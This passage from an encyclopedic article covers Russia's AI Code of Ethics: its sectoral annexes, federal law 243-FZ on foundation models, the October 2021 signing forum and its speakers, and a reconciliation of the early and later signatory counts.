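The Code allows for more detailed documents for particular industries, and several have followed, including codes for medicine and finance in 2025. Bank of Russia's *Five principles for using AI* (2025) describes the finance code, which the central bank wrote and sent to financial institutions. It is also advisory, but it is clearer than clause 2.5: institutions should tell clients when they are interacting with AI and let them refuse. They should also check the quality of their AI regularly. A bank may take advice from its own regulator more seriously than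 a promise to an industry association. In November 2025 the Alliance's site had a draft code for education, described as a "sectoral annex". It called for qualified assessment of whether AI systems used in teaching and research are useful, effective and ethically acceptable.

Russia's first federal law devoted to supporting AI is No. 243-FZ, which Putin signed on 26 July 2026, according to the state broadcaster Vesti. Its main provisions took effect on 1 September. The law deals with large foundation models, which are general-purpose models that developers build other software on. According to *AI in law* (2026), from the trade publication Sostav, these models have at least a billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The law supports Russian-made models and lets the Government decide when organisations must use them. Rules on labelling AI-made content take effect in March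 2027.

The law does not appear to change the Code's voluntary status. Neither the State Duma's announcement nor the coverage in the government newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* mentions the Code or any duty to join it. The law does contain ethical principles, including human rights and respect for traditional Russian spiritual and moral values, according to the technology publisher Open Systems. Officials were still drafting by-laws on those values in October.

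The law indirectly narrows the Code's scope for the largest models, because the Code covers only what legislation does not. Most credit-scoring models have far fewer than a billion parameters, so the bank in the example would still work under the Code and the central bank's advice.

A second proposal, a draft law on the safe use of AI that a group of experts published in October 2026, would change more. *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* described it alongside the new statute. It would create a register of trusted systems, let people refuse to deal with AI in certain cases and require a human to review significant decisions. If parliament passed it, the bank's rejected applicant might be able to demand the review that clause 3.1 only recommends. Valentin Malykh, who runs language-model development at an MTS subsidiary, doubted that legislation could keep up, saying that bills had been taking about half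 a year to pass the Duma while new leading models were appearing every week.

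## The signing on 26 October 2021 and the first signatories

The forum, "Ethics of Artificial Intelligence: The Beginning of Trust", took place at TASS in Moscow. The Analytical Center organised it, according to AI Alliance Russia. Chernyshenko hoped it would become a regular event, and the fourth took place in October 2024.

### Speakers and ceremony

Besides Chernyshenko, two officials from the President's staff attended, Tatyana Matveeva and Sergey Kiriyenko. AI Alliance Russia lists Kiriyenko, first deputy chief of staff of the Presidential Administration, as a guest. His presence shows that the Administration took an interest in the Code, but not that it helped with the drafting. HSE University does not include him in its list of people at the plenary session, so he may not have spoken.

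That list has four business leaders: Vyacheslav Nikolaev of MTS, Elena Bunina of Yandex, Alexander Vedyakhin of Sber and Natalia Kaspersky of the data-security company InfoWatch. All four companies signed the Code that day. The only other person on it from outside government is Fyodor Bondarchuk, a film director who chaired the board of the Lenfilm studio.

Chernyshenko called AI a "civilizational project". He said the drafters had received and worked through more than 300 proposals about the text, as reported in TASS's *Over 100 organizations will sign Code on AI ethics* (2021). The report does not give the number that led to changes. Matveeva expected the Code to give Russian developers confidence in taking their products abroad and to help them win acceptance there.

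The organisations signed a memorandum on joining the Code using Gosklyuch, a free state service that creates an electronic signature on a mobile phone and stores it in the protected e-government system. TASS reported that this was the first time anyone had used Gosklyuch to sign agreements. Rector Nikita Anisimov signed for HSE, and First Vice Rector Daria Kozlova for ITMO, a technical university in St Petersburg.

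### When "strong" AI would arrive

Kommersant reported that the speakers disagreed most about when to expect "strong" AI. The newspaper used the term for a system that has a self and makes its own choices. Anna Serebryanikova gave the shortest estimate, seven to ten years. Kirill Kaem, who ran innovation at the Skolkovo Foundation, thought it would take at least 15 years, and Igor Pivovarov thought it would take several decades.

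They may have meant different things by "strong AI". Serebryanikova said the date would depend on the industry, which fits a system that masters a single profession much better than a universal one. ITMO University used the term in this narrower sense. Its centre "Strong AI in Industry" works on AI that can match the creative work of a designer, engineer or manager, and Kozlova said the university was already developing it.

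Forum participants concluded that, as long as AI had no "inner self", it made sense to discuss only the ethics of the people who build and use it, not the ethics of AI itself. Some still wanted to prepare for more advanced AI. Alexander Osadchuk of the Defence Ministry warned that technologies were beginning to teach themselves and that nobody should miss the moment when "strong" AI appeared. Sergei Izrailit of Skolkovo said that if people built a truly intelligent machine now, they could not explain to it what was good and bad.

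One suggested remedy was machine-readable law, meaning law in a form that algorithms can follow. At best, this would teach a machine what is legal, but the Code exists for questions that the law does not answer.

### Whether start-ups can afford ethics

Yakov Somov advised start-ups to ignore ethics, arguing that a start-up fits into a production chain that belongs to large corporations and the state.

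Alexander Khanin, vice-president for AI at MTS, replied that a company cannot reach a high valuation without basic ethics in its "DNA". Andzhey Arshavsky of Gazprom Neft wanted start-ups to think broadly from the beginning.

The participants acknowledged that Russian companies did not yet require their developers to be ethical, but thought this might later become an important criterion for choosing suppliers. Somov was probably right about the incentives in 2021, because a start-up that spent money on ethics had few customers asking for it. His advice is still risky for buyers. If even a developer can miss the discriminatory patterns that Alexander Krainov described, a corporation that buys the finished product is less likely to find them. Iskander Bariev, a vice-rector of Innopolis University, wanted universities to teach ethics to AI students for a similar reason. Otherwise, he said, the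 problems would start at the very beginning.

### Who signed on the day

Accounts of the ceremony name between six and 17 organisations. The shortest list is the Alliance's own, which names only its six members. The fullest list, given by Chernyshenko in an interview with Kommersant a month later, has 25 names. It combines those who signed at the forum with a second group that joined at AI Journey, Sber's November conference. An article in the same issue names seven members of the second group, which leaves 18 for 26 October.

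The table shows who named each organisation as one of the first signatories. The last column gives Chernyshenko's list without the second group.

| Type | Organisation | TASS | HSE University | Kommersant | Chernyshenko |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance members | Sber | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| | Yandex | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| | VK (formerly Mail.ru) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| | MTS | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
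| | Gazprom Neft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| | Russian Direct Investment Fund | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Other companies | Rostelecom (telecoms) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| | Cian (property listings) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| | InfoWatch | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| State corporations and funds | Rosatom | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| | Skolkovo Foundation | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Universities and institutes | HSE University | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
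| | ITMO University | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| | Innopolis University | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| | Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology (MIPT) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| | Institute for System Programming | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| | MGIMO (the Foreign Ministry's university) | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| | Skoltech | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| | Kurchatov Institute | No | Yes | No | No |
| | Sirius Educational Centre | No | Yes | No | No |

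Most of the gaps look like carelessness or lack of space. TASS named no universities, but HSE and ITMO announced that they had signed. RUSSOFT's *Russia's Leading IT Companies Adopt the National Code of Ethics* (2021), which the software industry association published the next day, adds Skoltech and MIPT. HSE left out InfoWatch, although it had just listed the company's president among those at the plenary session. It also named the Skolkovo Foundation but not Skoltech, the university at Skolkovo, while Kommersant did the opposite, possibly because someone took the two for one organisation.

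Kommersant's wording also suggests that the software company ABBYY signed. The newspaper reported that Sberbank, Yandex and ABBYY already had their own rules and that the signatories "now also" include the others. No other list of signatories includes ABBYY, so the wording was probably imprecise.

The Kurchatov Institute, a state nuclear research centre, and Sirius, a centre for gifted schoolchildren, are harder to explain. Neither appears in the 2022 or 2023 version of the Alliance's public register of signatories, or in the October 2025 list. The first 18 names in the 2023 register are the 18 organisations that remain on Chernyshenko's list. The names after them broadly follow the sequence of later signing ceremonies, so the register seems to be in order of joining.

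It is therefore fairly certain that neither became a registered signatory. Their heads may still have signed something on the day, because the register does not list everyone who took part in a ceremony. For example, AI Alliance Russia's *Twenty organizations have joined the AI Ethics Code* (2022) names Foxtank Motors and Myagky Son among the companies that signed in Nizhny Novgorod that June, but neither company is in the 2022 or 2023 register under that name. HSE may also have worked from a list of expected signatories. Sirius at least was connected with the forum, since Maxim Fedorov, rector of the related Sirius University, spoke there.

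The best count of the first signatories is 18. Each appears in the register, on Chernyshenko's list, and in at least one account of the ceremony by TASS, HSE or RUSSOFT.

### The second group

The seven organisations that Kommersant names as joining at AI Journey were more specialised than most of the first group:

- VisionLabs, which makes facial-recognition software
- Nanosemantics, a chatbot developer
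- Dialog, a non-profit that works on the authorities' online communication with citizens
- the Speech Technology Center, which makes voice-recognition systems
- Cognitive Pilot, a developer of self-driving vehicles
- the AI centre of Bauman University in Moscow
- VEB Ventures, an investment fund in the group of the state development corporation VEB.RF

Kommersant says that eight organisations joined, as does AI Alliance Russia in its list of events, but neither names an eighth. These seven occupy places 19 to 25 in the register. The most likely candidate is the 26th, a debt-collection company called AktivBiznesKonsalt. Chernyshenko and Kommersant may both have missed it because its application was late or still being processed. But the register gives no dates, and AktivBiznesKonsalt could instead have been the first to join after the conference. The Alliance's total of "about 30" at that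 point does not settle the question, since it would be a generous rounding of either 25 or 26.

### The reasons they gave

Sber supported the code as a way to build trust in AI. Vedyakhin said AI has some independence in making decisions, and it is not always obvious how it makes them. He said people would not trust it without rules for its ethical use, and that more trust would help the country's AI industry grow. Nikolaev of MTS expected AI to bring breakthroughs in healthcare and education, but he also saw considerable public concern about it and thought this was the right time to set out principles.

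Speaking as an investor, Anatoly Braverman of the Russian Direct Investment Fund said that the Code was part of the infrastructure that engineers, users and investors need to succeed, and that the fund gave high priority to ethics and reputation. Kozlova gave ITMO's own research as her reason. She said people had to establish the ethical principles now to use "strong" AI safely in future.

These reasons are sensible, but none of the four speakers mentioned a product or practice that their organisation would change. ITMO also had a financial interest in good relations with the state. That same month its "strong" AI centre had won a grant of more than a billion roubles from the federal AI project, which the Code was about to become part of. There is no sign that the grant depended on signing.

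In its brochure for potential signatories, the Alliance tells companies that joining will strengthen their reputation, increase customers' confidence and let them communicate their position to the state. They would also join the self-regulation body "on equal terms" with the largest companies, which may have appealed more to a small developer than to a large company like Sber.

### The target of 100 and the later totals

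At the forum, Chernyshenko predicted that more than 100 organisations would sign by the end of 2021. A month later, when his list had 25 organisations, he still expected about 100.

The Code fell far short of 100 signatories by New Year. The 2023 register lists 44 names before the first ones from the Nizhny Novgorod ceremony of 2 June 2022. If the names are in order of joining, no more than 44 organisations had signed by New Year. After that ceremony the Alliance counted more than 60. The total reached "more than 100" on 23 August, nearly eight months late, according to AI Alliance Russia's *Technoprom 2022* (2022). AI Alliance Russia's *New organizations have joined the Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics* reports that Chernyshenko gave a total of 113 in November 2022. This looks too low, because the Alliance had announced more than 30 new signatories since August.

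Foreign organisations began to join in larger numbers in July 2023, when 15 companies from 12 countries signed at the Russia–Africa forum in St Petersburg. The Kenyan broadcaster KBC reported that the code had more than 180 Russian signatories by then.

The largest increase in signatories came on 18 September 2024. AI Alliance Russia's *TechCongress hosts mass signing of AI code of ethics* (2024) reports that 423 organisations joined that day, bringing the total to 820. Most joined as "associate signatories" through RUSSOFT and an association of AI laboratories. An associate declares support for the Code but takes no part in the Commission's work or in the system of ethics officers, so around half of the 820 signatories had no role in the main mechanisms for putting the Code into practice.

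This matters because supporters use the total as an argument for the Code. At the same ceremony, Senator Irina Rukavishnikova said that the growing number of participants made the Code's norms universal and that these norms might become the basis for federal laws. A company's joining as a member of a trade association is weak evidence that the norms are universal.

By June 2025 the code had over 900 signatories. One article from that year gives a figure of more than 50 international companies, while AI Alliance Russia's *AI Code of Ethics expands international recognition* (2025) gives more than 80. The two figures are compatible because the article was written before 33 organisations from 22 countries joined at a ceremony in Nizhny Novgorod. The June 2025 register of foreign signatories includes IT companies from Nigeria and Zambia and two universities in Uganda.

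In April 2026 the counter on the Code's website stood at 1,294. The site's list of events includes only one signing ceremony after June 2025, held that September, when 73 organisations joined. Three associations also signed there, and their members may account for much of the remaining increase.

Apart from the associates, most new signatories in Russia were small IT companies, regional universities, medical institutions and state-owned firms. Many signed at regional technology conferences, often with a governor or minister present. Large industrial users also joined, including Russian Railways, the petrochemicals company Sibur and the pipeline operator Transneft. Federal agencies were slower to join. In August 2022 the Alliance said more than 40 federal bodies were interested, but the 2023 register lists only three: the industrial safety regulator, the transport inspectorate and the agency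 for cultural cooperation abroad.

Regional authorities were keener to sign. AI Alliance Russia's *AEF 2024* (2024) lists two ministries, the regional court and a soybean research institute among the new signatories from Amur Region. Volgograd's puppet theatre and planetarium had already joined. The Alliance's six members, which Chernyshenko described as the leaders in developing and introducing AI in Russia, had all signed on the first day.
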